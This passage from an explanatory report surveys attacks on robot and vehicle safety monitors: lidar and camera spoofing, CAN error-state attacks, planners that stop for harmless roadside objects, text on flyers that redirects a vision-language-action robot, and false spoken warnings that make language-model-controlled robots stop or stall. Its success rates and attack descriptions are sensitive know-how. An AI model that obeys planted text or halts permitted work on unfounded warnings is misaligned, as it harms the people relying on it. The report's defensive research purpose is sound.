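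Small modelling errors can also make a system look more resilient than it is. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's model from its own data, an error of about 0.14 percent raised the calculated number of attacked channels it could tolerate from one to three. The test checks whether a difference between two states is visible at all, and the error made some invisible differences look faintly visible. Real measurement noise would hide them. Al-Eryani therefore recommends stating how visible a difference must be before it counts.

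### Safety or availability

When the condition fails, the monitor may be left with several possible states, some safe and some unsafe. If it picks one, an attacker may be able to steer it to the wrong choice. If it stops the machine whenever the possible states differ, it will often stop unnecessarily. A third option is to stop only when at least one possible state lies outside the trigger set.

Al-Eryani simulated these options during one attack on the network, where a load above 1 counted as unsafe:

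| Monitor's rule | Fallback took over | Highest load |
|---|---|---|
| Accept one possible state, chosen by the attacker | Never | 52.9 |
| Fall back when the possible states disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Fall back when any possible state is outside the trigger set | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| Combine all readings by ordinary least squares | Step 14 | 0.77 |

Least squares, a standard way of fitting an estimate to conflicting readings, also kept the network safe in this test. It underestimated the load but still triggered the fallback in time. Al-Eryani does not recommend it, and one successful test does not guarantee that it will always keep the network safe.

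Under Al-Eryani's assumptions, the third rule keeps the system safe however many possible states there are, because the true state is always among them. The condition on 2q channels determines availability. If the system does not meet this condition, the range of possible states may be so wide that the machine stays in fallback all the time. An attacker who can drive the system to the edge of the trigger set can force a fallback at will, whichever rule the monitor uses.

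Drones and walking robots cannot simply stop, so this trade is less reassuring for them than for the warehouse cart. The theorem assumes that the fallback keeps the system safe once the fallback has control, but landing and balancing also need sensors. If the attacker has corrupted those sensors, handing over control may not help.

Some designs avoid a full handover by looking for an action that would be safe in every possible state. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, tested a safety filter of this kind on a simulated vehicle with two of its five sensors spoofed. The filter kept the vehicle in its permitted lane. Without it, the vehicle left the lane while its remote controller's data showed it on course. Any three of the sensors were enough to determine the vehicle's state, except in a few special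 kinds of motion. With less redundancy, there may be no action that is safe in every possible state. For example, if a person could be either just ahead of a cart or just behind it, neither direction is safe.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Ordinary measurement error forces a choice between false trips and missed trips even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the cart must stop for a person 3 metres away but not for one on a walkway 3.3 metres away. Its distance sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The chance of an error on a single reading depends on the threshold:

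| Cart stops if the reading is below | Missed trip, person at 3 m | False trip, person at 3.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 m | 16% | 2.3% |
| 3.2 m | 2.3% | 16% |

The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that elevator doors can reopen needlessly with little harm, because people can usually take the stairs. One pilot said of the F-16 system that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. They also measured how late pilots would pull up from a dive, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

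*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) measured the same trade-off in monitors for a camera system that detects cars. A neural-network monitor missed the fewest dangerous errors but raised needless alarms on 77 percent of the images. The paper's own monitor cut needless alarms to 3 percent but showed no gain in safety on that test. Salvi and colleagues attribute this partly to the test, which covered only conditions where the camera system was already fairly reliable.

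If engineers know the rate of random errors, they can calculate the remaining risk. For example, if a monitor misses one hazard in 1,000 and the cart meets ten hazards a year, the monitor will miss one hazard per century on average. Al-Eryani credits Kaczmarek (2026) with the strongest guarantee of this kind, which limits the probability of failure over a given period and accounts for missed trips, false trips and slow detection. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) also uses probabilities to model how faults spread through a self-driving car's software.

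An attacker can invalidate those rates. If someone adds half a metre to every distance reading, the cart with the 3.2-metre threshold will miss a person at 3 metres 99.9 percent of the time instead of 2.3 percent. Al-Eryani's approach avoids this problem by limiting how many channels the attacker controls, rather than how often or how badly those channels err.

Measurement noise still matters under attack, because it makes the possible states harder to tell apart. For the third rule above, Al-Eryani calculated how far apart the trigger threshold and the normal operating limit must be to avoid needless fallbacks:

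gap ≥ 2 × noise ÷ visibility

Here, noise is the largest total measurement error over the monitor's time window. Visibility measures how strongly a difference in the safety-relevant output shows up in the readings after the worst 2q channels are removed. In the example network, the gap was 0.1 and the visibility 0.913. That gap was large enough for a noise level of 0.03, which required about 0.07, but not for a noise level of 0.1, which required about 0.22. At the higher noise level, the designer would then need better sensors, a higher threshold or a lower operating limit. A higher threshold gives the fallback less room to recover, and a lower limit restricts what the learned controller can do.

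### Authentic data can be false

Encryption and digital signatures can prove which device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message is true. If someone shines a laser into the cart's distance sensor, the sensor may measure 6 metres when the person is 2 metres away, then sign and send the wrong number. The signature is still valid because the attacker changed the measurement before the sensor signed it.

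A signature still helps against an intruder on the cart's internal network, who could otherwise forge readings from every sensor at once. In the theorem's terms, it can reduce the number of channels an attacker controls. But it doesn't make a channel trusted if the attacker can reach the sensor itself.

Authentic, accurate data can also serve an attacker, as when someone steps in front of the cart to make it stop. Al-Eryani tested a similar case in which an attacker's phones created real traffic and reported it accurately. The network stayed safe with up to two extra sessions per period but became overloaded at five. The monitor correctly switched to its fallback, but the fallback could not handle the load, so neither better authentication nor more accurate measurements would have helped.

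Checking whether sources agree does not solve the problem either. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports matched the others' predictions. When one agent's report was wrong, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When an attacker corrupted the measurements the agents used, no score fell below 0.48, even as the load reached 35 times the safe limit, because every agent had correctly processed the data it received. To catch the attack, the monitor would have needed at least one measurement that the attacker could not influence.

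## Experiments: false signals sent to sensors

A digital signature cannot correct a measurement that was false before the sensor signed it. Researchers have produced false measurements in every main type of sensor on robots and vehicles, but the effects on the machine have ranged from none to a collision. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on these attacks and the defences against them. It traces the attacks from the sensor through the vehicle's software to find what would have to happen for them to change how the vehicle moves.

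### The assumption behind each sensor

Cameras, lidars and radars measure light or radio waves, and software infers from these measurements that a car or a person is present. The inference depends on an assumption about where the signal came from, and an attacker tries to make that assumption false. The limits in the last column come from the review by Zhang and colleagues.

| Sensor | What it measures | Assumption an attacker can break | What limits the attack |
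|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | How long a laser pulse takes to return | The returning light is an echo of the sensor's own pulse | Distance, viewing angle and protective features in newer sensors |
| Camera | The brightness and colour of light from each direction | Whatever looks like a stop sign is one, and whatever doesn't is not | Lighting, and the changing view as the vehicle moves |
| Radar | The delay and frequency shift of returning radio waves | The waves are echoes of the sensor's own signal | Signals weaken with distance, and some attacks must run without a break |
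| Satellite positioning | The arrival times of signals from several satellites | The signals come from the satellites | Precision of only a few metres, and other sensors that disagree |
| Motion sensors | The movement of microscopic parts in accelerometers and gyroscopes | Only the machine's own motion moves those parts | The attacker has to be close and well aimed, and shielding helps |

The same false reading matters more on some machines than on others. A drone cannot stay level without its motion sensors, and the PX4 autopilot runs its fastest control loop about 400 times a second, which leaves little time to correct an error. Some flight controllers carry several motion sensors that resonate differently, so a single sound is less likely to disturb them all. Cars are steadier, but many use radar for automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, so spoofing that radar can directly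 attack a safety monitor.

Some sensors also contain their own monitors. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found that electromagnetic interference can disturb a lidar's receiving circuit, its beam-steering parts and its internal monitoring sensors, even though lidars are strictly tested for electromagnetic compatibility. According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind of interference can alter the recorded points or switch the lidar off.

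### Lidar spoofing at driving speed

Early experiments showed that false lidar points do not always make driving software detect a false obstacle. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) fed spoofed points to Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and none of the direct attempts made it detect an object. A real car about 7 metres away produced many more points, across a much wider angle, than the spoofing equipment could. Later attacks got around this limit by arranging a few points to exploit weaknesses in the detection software, but nearly all the physical tests used a sensor that was stationary or moving at no more than 5 kilometres per hour.

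In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to erase a pedestrian from a moving car's lidar data, using spoofing equipment beside a private road. A person drove the car, which had the lidar on its roof, at six speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour, with four runs at each. The spoofing equipment started working when the car was about 110 metres away. For safety, the pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane.

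The team tested two lidars, each with different detection software. One lidar, the Hesai AT128, marks its own pulses so that it can reject light from other sources, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. The team used a modified attack to get past this feature. The table shows how often the software missed the pedestrian at 60 kilometres per hour, with and without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128, attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack |
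|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

The attack on the Livox hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away. Sato and colleagues give this as the braking distance at this speed, not counting reaction time. If a pedestrian in the lane became visible at that point and the car took half a second to react, it would still be going about 39 kilometres per hour when it hit them. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

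With the Hesai, the software missed the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres about as often without an attack as with one, so the 50 percent figure is no evidence that the attack worked at that range. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, but a car that detects someone at 35 metres can still stop.

Adding a false object was easier on an older lidar that scans in a fixed pattern. With the car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, the team placed about 1,000 false points in front of it at a distance of 20 to 30 metres. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which prevents this attack because the attacker cannot predict when a false pulse should arrive.

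None of these tests at speed involved a car that was driving itself. To test self-driving, Sato and colleagues used a small vehicle with the older type of lidar, running the open-source self-driving system Autoware. It stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it during the attack, after accelerating to at most 5 kilometres per hour. In a second test at up to 15 kilometres per hour, the attack made the vehicle stop in front of a wall that did not exist and stay there until the attack ended. Sato and colleagues give no success rate for these tests.

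One set of experiments shows that spoofing works at 60 kilometres per hour, and the other shows that it can cause a crash. The two are more convincing together, but it is still an inference that spoofing at that speed would cause a crash, especially in a commercial robotaxi, which may have defences that Autoware lacks. Sato and colleagues expect the erasing attack to be easy to detect because it leaves a distinctive scatter of random points. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) later covered detection as well as the attacks.

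### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Stickers, printed patches and projected light can make detection software misread a traffic sign or miss it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks of this type on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked very reliably against certain functions but did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

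A likely reason is that once a commercial car's software has recognized a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it, even if the camera loses sight of it. An attacker therefore has to hide the sign in every image as the car approaches.

Suppose a camera takes 20 images of a stop sign, and a sticker has a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each one. If the images are independent, the chance that the sign stays hidden in all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. A laboratory that scored single images would report 90 percent for the same sticker. Real images are not independent, because a sticker that works in one usually works in the next, so the true chance of hiding the sign in all 20 would be between 12 and 90 percent.

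Memory protects against missed signs, but it can make false ones more of a problem. If the software recognizes a fake speed limit in only 10 percent of images, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 images is about 88 percent, and the car then stores the false limit. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring several detections before the car stores a sign, but that also delays its response to real signs.

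The low overall success rate does not protect the owner of a car on which one of these attacks works reliably. The cars' software may have changed since the tests.

### From a false detection to a wrong movement

Reviews of this research emphasize different outcomes after a sensor has been fooled. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes perception errors as spreading through the rest of the system and growing. Zhang and colleagues found that this can happen, but that errors often stop before they affect the vehicle's movement.

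Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can stop some of these attacks. If an attacker erases a car from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. How much this helps depends on how the software resolves the disagreement. Some attacks have succeeded by targeting situations in which the software gives the lidar data more weight than the camera data, and others by using a single physical object that both sensors fail to detect. Few researchers have tested attacks against sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues examined, only four had been tried against a system that uses it.

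Sato and colleagues also doubt that fusion is currently a sufficient defence. They point out that cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors have known weaknesses too, and that each additional sensor costs money and may give attackers another way in.

Tracking is another obstacle for an attacker. Most vehicles follow each object over time, so an object that disappears from one image stays in the vehicle's plans for a while, and the vehicle may not react to an object that appears in only one image. An attacker usually has to keep the error going. In one experiment on motion prediction, sustaining a false prediction for six images in a row was much harder than causing it once.

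If the attacker does manage this, tracking and prediction can make the effect worse. Placing a false object within about 5 metres of a modern lidar is difficult, because nearby objects normally produce dense, detailed points. But a moving false object further away may be enough to make the vehicle brake, if the software predicts that it will cross the vehicle's path. Zhang and colleagues consider this attack more feasible than faking a sudden obstacle at close range.

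An attack's success can also depend on details of the software. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car distorted its apparent position. The prediction software then predicted that the parked car would move, so the approaching vehicle braked. Zhang and colleagues note that Apollo would not react like this, because it makes no such prediction for a stationary object. Earlier attacks had also fooled a neural network that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. These features were meant to deal with ordinary noise, but they may cause an attack developed on a simpler system to fail.

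An error about a robot's own position tends to spread further than an error about a single object, because the robot will also misplace everything it detects and may plan a route through a wall. Many robots find their position by matching lidar scans to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world spoofing attack on this method while a robot travelled a long distance. It introduces a score for how vulnerable the matching is to spoofing, which operators could also use to decide where a robot needs a second way of finding its position.

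### Accidental and deliberate versions of the same failure

Flashing emergency lights can make camera software stop detecting a vehicle, whether the lights belong to a police car or to someone trying to cause a crash. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) began *PaniCar* with 16 documented cases in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators had identified distracted drivers as a primary cause, and the researchers wanted to know whether the lights could also have contributed.

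Researchers mounted emergency lights on ordinary cars and filmed them with seven driver-assistance cameras, including the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They then ran four widely used detection programs on the footage. In the Tesla footage, the programs' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, the scores rose and fell at the same rate as the flashes, and three programs' scores dropped below 0.4 at times. In one pair of images, the score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The effect was strongest in the dark.

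With a lower detection threshold, the system would keep detecting the car but would make more false detections. The team also tried three tracking programs, and none made up for the lost detections.

These results do not establish why the Teslas crashed, because the team tested open-source detection programs and Tesla's own may behave differently. However, the US road-safety regulator told the team it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its program for rewarding people who report security flaws. That may be a reasonable limit for such a program, but someone at the company still needs to be responsible for a flaw that also causes accidents.

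Feldman and colleagues designed one defence against both accidents and attacks. It filters the glare out of the image and adds a second detection program trained on pictures with artificial flashing lights. In some of those pictures, they put the lights in random places instead of on a vehicle's roof. Accidents alone would have given them no reason to do this, but an attacker could leave a light on the ground or in a tree.

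On two of the detection programs, the defence raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest scores by 0.33. The test used videos of real emergency vehicles, so it measured protection against accidental interference from their lights. It did not show how the defence would perform if someone changed the lights to get around it.

Researchers did test that difference on lidar. Manufacturers introduced pulse fingerprinting so that lidars on nearby vehicles would not interfere with one another, but it also hinders spoofing. On two lidars with this feature, Sato and colleagues found that the best earlier attack could erase only about 20 percent of the points in the target area. Their own attack, adapted to the feature, erased at least 96 percent. On a third lidar, the fingerprinting was so simple that the earlier attack worked unchanged.

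Making the fingerprint more complex would help against attackers, but Sato and colleagues point out that this takes more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Using the existing power for authentication instead would shorten the lidar's detection range. This conflict between safety and security limits how far manufacturers can strengthen the feature.

Reflections are a third example. Glass walls can create ghosts in lidar data by accident, and *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to deceive a vehicle's lidar deliberately. The mirrors reflect the lidar's own light, so a fingerprint in that light would presumably not reveal the attack. A defence that recognizes impossible reflections could help against both glass and mirrors. The paper proposes checking the scene with a thermal camera, but did not test this in a working self-driving system. Its experiments used one family of lidars,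 at low speed in clear, dry weather.

A shared defence is most promising when it addresses the physical cause, such as glare or reflection, and not just the circumstances in which accidents usually happen. It still needs a separate test against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Text that a robot reads as a command

Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written or spoken instructions directly into movements. Unlike older detection software, these models can read, so the text on a nearby sign, poster or label may influence what the robot does, even if its owner never gave it that instruction.

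This is a physical form of prompt injection, in which a language model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as information. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), the university's research on the problem began with an idea a graduate student proposed in a security course. Alvaro Cardenas, who taught the course, expects robots designed to interact naturally with people to rely on models that combine vision and language.

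*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misleading signs from attacks on the camera. Disturbing the image with a laser gives the robot false data. With a misleading sign, the camera and the text recognition may both work perfectly, and the mistake is to let the words control what the robot does. Better cameras would not prevent that mistake, and might even make the text easier to read.

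In June 2026, the Taiwanese technology news site iThome reported on a demonstration by VicOne, a company that sells security products for vehicles and robots. VicOne had trained a robot dog to make a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman, and to take a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer. At a security conference in Taiwan, its researchers placed a flyer in front of the woman's picture. The flyer had bold text about fighting, and the robot dog then punched instead of making the heart.

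The demonstration illustrates the idea clearly, but it is weak evidence about robots in general. VicOne trained the model, chose both gestures and wrote the flyer, and the report does not give the number of attempts. The robot had already learned to punch, so the flyer only switched it from one learned gesture to another. The flyer also covered part of the picture, so a comparison with a blank flyer, or one about another subject, would show how much of the effect came from the words.

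Academic work has tested these models more systematically, and not only with text. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* examined attacks that destabilize a robot's actions and attacks that steer it towards a movement the attacker chooses. An unstable movement may be just as dangerous as a chosen one for someone standing next to a robot arm, and an attacker who only wants to cause disruption does not need precise control.

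Robots cannot safely ignore all the text around them, because some of it, such as a wet-floor sign, is there for safety. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests both whether a model follows the visual cues it is authorized to follow and whether it disregards the others. According to the paper, earlier work treated all visual cues as authorized and mostly recorded whether the robot finished its task. That measure can miss cases where a robot finishes its task but also follows a stranger's instruction along the way.

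It is unclear whether the obstacles that stop many attacks on self-driving cars would also protect these robots. Zhang and colleagues reviewed only vehicles with separate stages for perception, tracking, prediction and planning, not end-to-end models. Liu and colleagues point out that a vision-language-action model may not have a separate scene description or plan. Without these, there are fewer places to filter out an error, and a safety monitor has less to inspect before the robot moves.

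### Why success rates do not show how often attacks happen

A laboratory success rate answers a narrow question, namely how often an attack works once someone with the right equipment has decided to try it. The number of failures on real roads also depends on how often people try, and on how often a successful deception leads to harm:

harmful attacks per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt works × chance that harm follows

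The experiments mainly measure how often an attack works when someone tries it, and only under the conditions tested. As an invented example, suppose an attack works 96 percent of the time, but someone tries it on only one trip in ten million. It would fool a car about once in 10.4 million trips. If glare occurs on one trip in a thousand and fools the car 1 percent of the time, it would do so once in 100,000 trips, or about 100 times as often as the attack.

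The number of attempted attacks could also change quickly, unlike the amount of glare. The roadside equipment that Sato and colleagues built is expensive and requires expertise, while a printed sign costs almost nothing. An attack that many people can afford to try can cause trouble even if it rarely works.

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots that use large AI models, and found that researchers concentrated on perception and on the commands that turn a model's decisions into movement. They warn that such counts measure researchers' attention, not the probability of an attack. Researchers may choose a target because it is affordable or has open-source software.

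Test conditions can bias the results in either direction. Experimenters choose straight roads, good weather and a known sensor, which makes the attack more likely to succeed. They also drive slowly and keep people out of the lane, which may hide how serious the consequences would be.

Reports from vehicles in use could eventually provide better numbers, but only if someone can recognize an attack afterwards. A laser that briefly deceives a lidar leaves no damage, and a sign can be gone before anyone investigates. If a vehicle stores only the list of objects it detected, a pedestrian hidden by an attack looks the same as one the software missed. The raw lidar points might still contain the random scatter that reveals the attack, but storing them for every trip takes far more space.

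## Experiments: attacks that use the safety response itself

A cautious robot acts on weak evidence of danger, so an attacker who can supply such evidence can make it stop, slow down or refuse a task. The attacker may not need to hide anything from the robot or break any part of it.

The caution is usually reasonable. Suppose that failing to stop for a real hazard is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing. The warehouse cart should then stop whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about 1 in 1,000. Even if an attacker sends so many false warnings that only 1 in 100 is real, the cart should still stop for every warning. To avoid the unnecessary stops without ignoring real hazards, it needs better evidence about each warning, which Al-Eryani's theorem shows a monitor sometimes cannot get.

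### A network that disconnects healthy parts

An early example involves CAN, the network that connects a car's electronic control units, which are small computers that run the engine, brakes and other functions. A faulty unit that keeps sending garbled messages could block the others' messages, so each unit keeps a count of its own errors. A failed transmission adds 8 to the count and a successful one subtracts 1. If the count passes 255, the unit disconnects itself.

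*Error Handling of In-vehicle Networks Makes Them Vulnerable* (Cho and Shin, 2016) showed that an attacker who already controls one unit can make a healthy unit's transmissions fail until that unit disconnects. The healthy unit is correctly following a rule based on the assumption that a unit whose transmissions keep failing must be defective.

On a test bench with three units, the attack worked in all 1,000 trials. Cho and Shin then tried it on two stationary cars. They raised the error count of one of the car's own units in 13 of 15 attempts on a Honda and 14 of 15 on a Hyundai. The only unit they disconnected in each car was one they had attached to its network themselves. It is fairly safe to infer that the attack would also disconnect a factory-fitted unit, but they did not demonstrate this.

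A car that loses a unit this way usually enters a "limp home" mode, with warning lights and reduced functions, such as a limit on engine speed. Authentication codes don't prevent the attack, because it interrupts a message before any receiver can check the code. The symptoms look like an ordinary electrical fault. Cho and Shin proposed resetting a unit when its errors come with a pattern that ordinary faults cannot produce.

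Nine years later, the problem had no effective defence. In *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road*, Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 150 papers on the security of these networks and rated attacks on a unit's error state as easy to reproduce. Of the 107 papers that proposed defences, 88 mainly protected message integrity and only 5 mainly protected availability.

One proposed defence uses the same rule to force the attacking unit to disconnect. Serag and colleagues point out that this could be dangerous. If the compromised unit controls the brakes and is only disrupting the entertainment system, disconnecting it would do far more harm than the attack.

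### Planners that stop on an empty road

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) looks for a similar weakness in behavioural planners, the software that decides whether a self-driving car should stop, change lanes or keep going. It defines situations in which a car should continue, for instance when every obstacle is outside its lane, and then searches automatically for harmless-looking objects that still make the planner keep the car from continuing.

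Wan and colleagues tested three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware and found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination by blocking a lane change, and one could cause an emergency stop. They traced eight of the flaws to excessive caution and the other to a probable programming error.

In one simulation, a car stopped for cardboard boxes beside a clear road and was still stopped about 30 minutes later. The team also had a person drive a real car past roadside objects and gave its lidar data to the planner. The planner chose to stop in every frame, though the car kept moving because the person was in control. The objects were real, and the software had located them correctly.

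A patch could fix the programming error. The other eight flaws are harder to fix, because the margins that attackers exploit also protect a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margins to the car's speed, since a slower car needs less room. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, but they tested neither idea.

Cautious vehicles can also trap each other without an attacker. *STCLocker* (2025) searched simulations for deadlocks, in which several automated vehicles all wait for one another, and found them at intersections and highway merges. Reviewers confirmed about 70 percent of the deadlocks it reported. A planner that resolved these deadlocks would therefore be useful even if nobody attacked it.

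### Spoken warnings to robots that use language models

Engineers can change a planner's safety margin in its code, but a language model that decides whether to stop has no such number to adjust, so the usual remedy is to change its instructions. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, by Jonathan Steinberg and Oren Gal at the University of Haifa, tested how well this works.

The study used four models that accept images and text: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. In each trial, a model chose one of 25 actions for a simulated home robot, given a computer-generated picture of a household scene, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech.

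In the attack trials, the transcript included a short false safety warning. Steinberg and Gal tried 15 warnings, repeating each condition 20 times for single warnings and 10 times for combinations. They ran the trials with ordinary instructions and with six sets of defensive ones.

They measured how often the robot stopped and a broader "disruption success rate", which is the share of trials in which the model stopped, called a person needlessly, or only acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. The table compares results for the five most effective warnings under ordinary instructions and under an instruction to distrust all audio.

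| Model | Stopped, ordinary instructions | Any disruption, ordinary instructions | Stopped, told to distrust audio | Any disruption, told to distrust audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71% | 77% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70% | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45% | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 96% | 10% | 98% |

These results are close to worst cases. Across all 15 warnings, the models stopped between 9.6 and 40.4 percent of the time under ordinary instructions. Without an attack, they stopped needlessly in less than 0.5 percent of trials.

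When Qwen was told to distrust audio, it rarely stopped, but the warnings still delayed the robot. In 88 percent of trials, Qwen replied that it had heard the warning and would not act on it, which used up a turn in which the robot should have continued its task. One such reply causes little delay, but a steady supply of warnings could keep the robot replying instead of working.

The 98 percent figure overstates the attack's effect, because Qwen often gave such replies without an attack. Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 percentage points of it to the attack. Even that number is uncertain, because the paper gives inconsistent figures for how often Qwen was disrupted without an attack.

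Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption but do not remove it. This conclusion fits the results for Qwen better than those for Gemini, whose total disruption fell from 77 to 5 percent. In four-turn conversations, however, the attack disrupted Gemini in 31 percent of the affected turns despite the same instruction. The other three models ranged from 34 to 79 percent.

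Instructing the models to distrust audio also had a serious drawback, because all four then responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazard warnings. A false warning can use the same words as a real one, so a rule based only on the words cannot block false warnings and keep real ones.

Some of the other defences asked the model to look for more evidence, but it often had none to consult:

- **Obey only registered voices.** The model received a transcript, from which it could not recognize a voice. It still stopped in 58 percent of trials on average.
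- **Check the warning against the camera.** This reduced stops to 31 percent on average, but many real hazards are not visible on camera.
- **Wait for several consistent warnings.** This reduced stops the most, to 9 percent on average, but someone trapped by a robot may only be able to shout once.

Counting warnings has another weakness. Several different warnings stopped the robot more often than one warning repeated, possibly because the models treated the different warnings as independent evidence. But all the warnings came through one microphone, so they were no more independent than readings from two identical sensors hit by the same laser.

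Qwen, at least, seems to stop under attack because of a general tendency to follow instructions, rather than because of its safety training. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of the model from which someone had removed much of that training. It stopped in 14.5 percent of trials, slightly more than the original's 13.8 percent, and it was frequently disrupted even without an attack.

Steinberg and Gal recommend identifying the speaker before the words reach the model, or moving the decision to stop into a separate safety system, but they tested neither remedy. They also used no physical robot, so their results show which action the model chose, not what a machine would do next. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that, unlike attacks that slow a system by overloading it, this one does not work by giving the model extra computation. A monitor that watches for unusual computing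 load would therefore probably miss it.

### Legitimate tasks that defeat a safety filter

A safety filter sits between a robot's main controller and its motors. It checks each movement command and, if the command would bring the robot too close to an obstacle, replaces it with the most similar command the safety rules allow. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that ordinary requests can put a humanoid robot in a position where the filter no longer works.

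They considered a robot that serves several people and may fit a new request in before finishing an earlier one. The robot can complete the original task safely if it isn't interrupted, and it can also complete the added task, but the added task leaves its arms in a different position or moving differently. When the robot returns to the original task, it may get stuck or hit something. This attack can therefore directly cause a collision, as well as a needless stop.

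The cause is a setting for how quickly the robot must move away from danger. If the setting is too low, an arm that is already moving fast may hit the obstacle before the correction takes effect. If it is too high, the filter may require a movement the motors cannot produce, which leaves no acceptable command. In one case Bao and colleagues examined, raising the setting prevented the failure at first, but raising it further brought the failure back.

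The right value depends on the robot's posture, task and surroundings, so one fixed value cannot suit every situation. The filters also choose only the next command, without checking whether it leads to a position with no safe way out.

The attacker in this study knows which filter the robot uses, how it is configured, where the obstacles are, and where the original task begins and ends. Bao and colleagues argue that someone could learn this by examining an identical robot and observing the room. During the attack, the attacker only makes a request that any user could make. The researchers assume that the robot will insert the request into its schedule and do not test how an attacker would arrange that.

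Bao and colleagues tested seven types of filter in a simulator called SPARK and found at least one failure for each. In these first tests, they chose both the obstacle's position and the added task, which made failures easier to find. They then reproduced one failure per filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, using only its upper body and stationary obstacles. Wider physical testing would have risked wrecking a robot that costs about $50,000.

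To measure how easily an attacker could find an added task that causes a failure, the researchers selected simulated scenarios already known to be vulnerable and tried 125 added tasks in each. Tasks chosen at random caused a failure 35.2 percent of the time, and tasks chosen by a search program did so 65.5 percent of the time. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 35 in one place and 40 in another. Its abstract also reports that the search program found three times as many attacks as a baseline, but its results give 1.86 times as many.

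Neither percentage measures how often a robot in a real hospital or warehouse would be vulnerable, and Bao and colleagues say they do not know. But if about a third of randomly chosen requests cause a failure in a vulnerable setting, a well-meaning user could easily cause one by accident.

The simplest remedy Bao and colleagues propose is to stop the robot from inserting new tasks among those it has already scheduled. That would also make a nurse with an urgent request wait. Filters that adjust their settings or plan further ahead would avoid this delay, but reliable versions are still a research problem. They also consider a monitor that halts the robot after a collision, but warn that it would need a new kind of emergency stop, since existing ones can make a humanoid fall.

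### When a false stop is dangerous

Collisions are a safety problem, but many people see a needless stop as only a nuisance. *From Research to Practice* (2026) asked industry practitioners to assess methods for testing self-driving systems. The practitioners considered deadlocks between vehicles less critical than collisions and not a current priority, though they expected these to matter more in large fleets. Steinberg and Gal concede that an attacker close enough to play a sound to a robot could unplug it or block its path instead.

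For the warehouse cart, the objection is mostly right. Ten false stops of five minutes each would take up 50 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or about 10 percent of the cart's working time. Any danger comes mainly from what people do after a stop. If someone has to restart the cart by walking into an aisle where other carts are still moving, each false stop exposes a person to a risk that the cart's automation was meant to remove.

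On a fast road, the stop itself can cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) brakes hard for no reason while another car follows one second behind at the same speed. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both cars slow by 8 metres per second every second.

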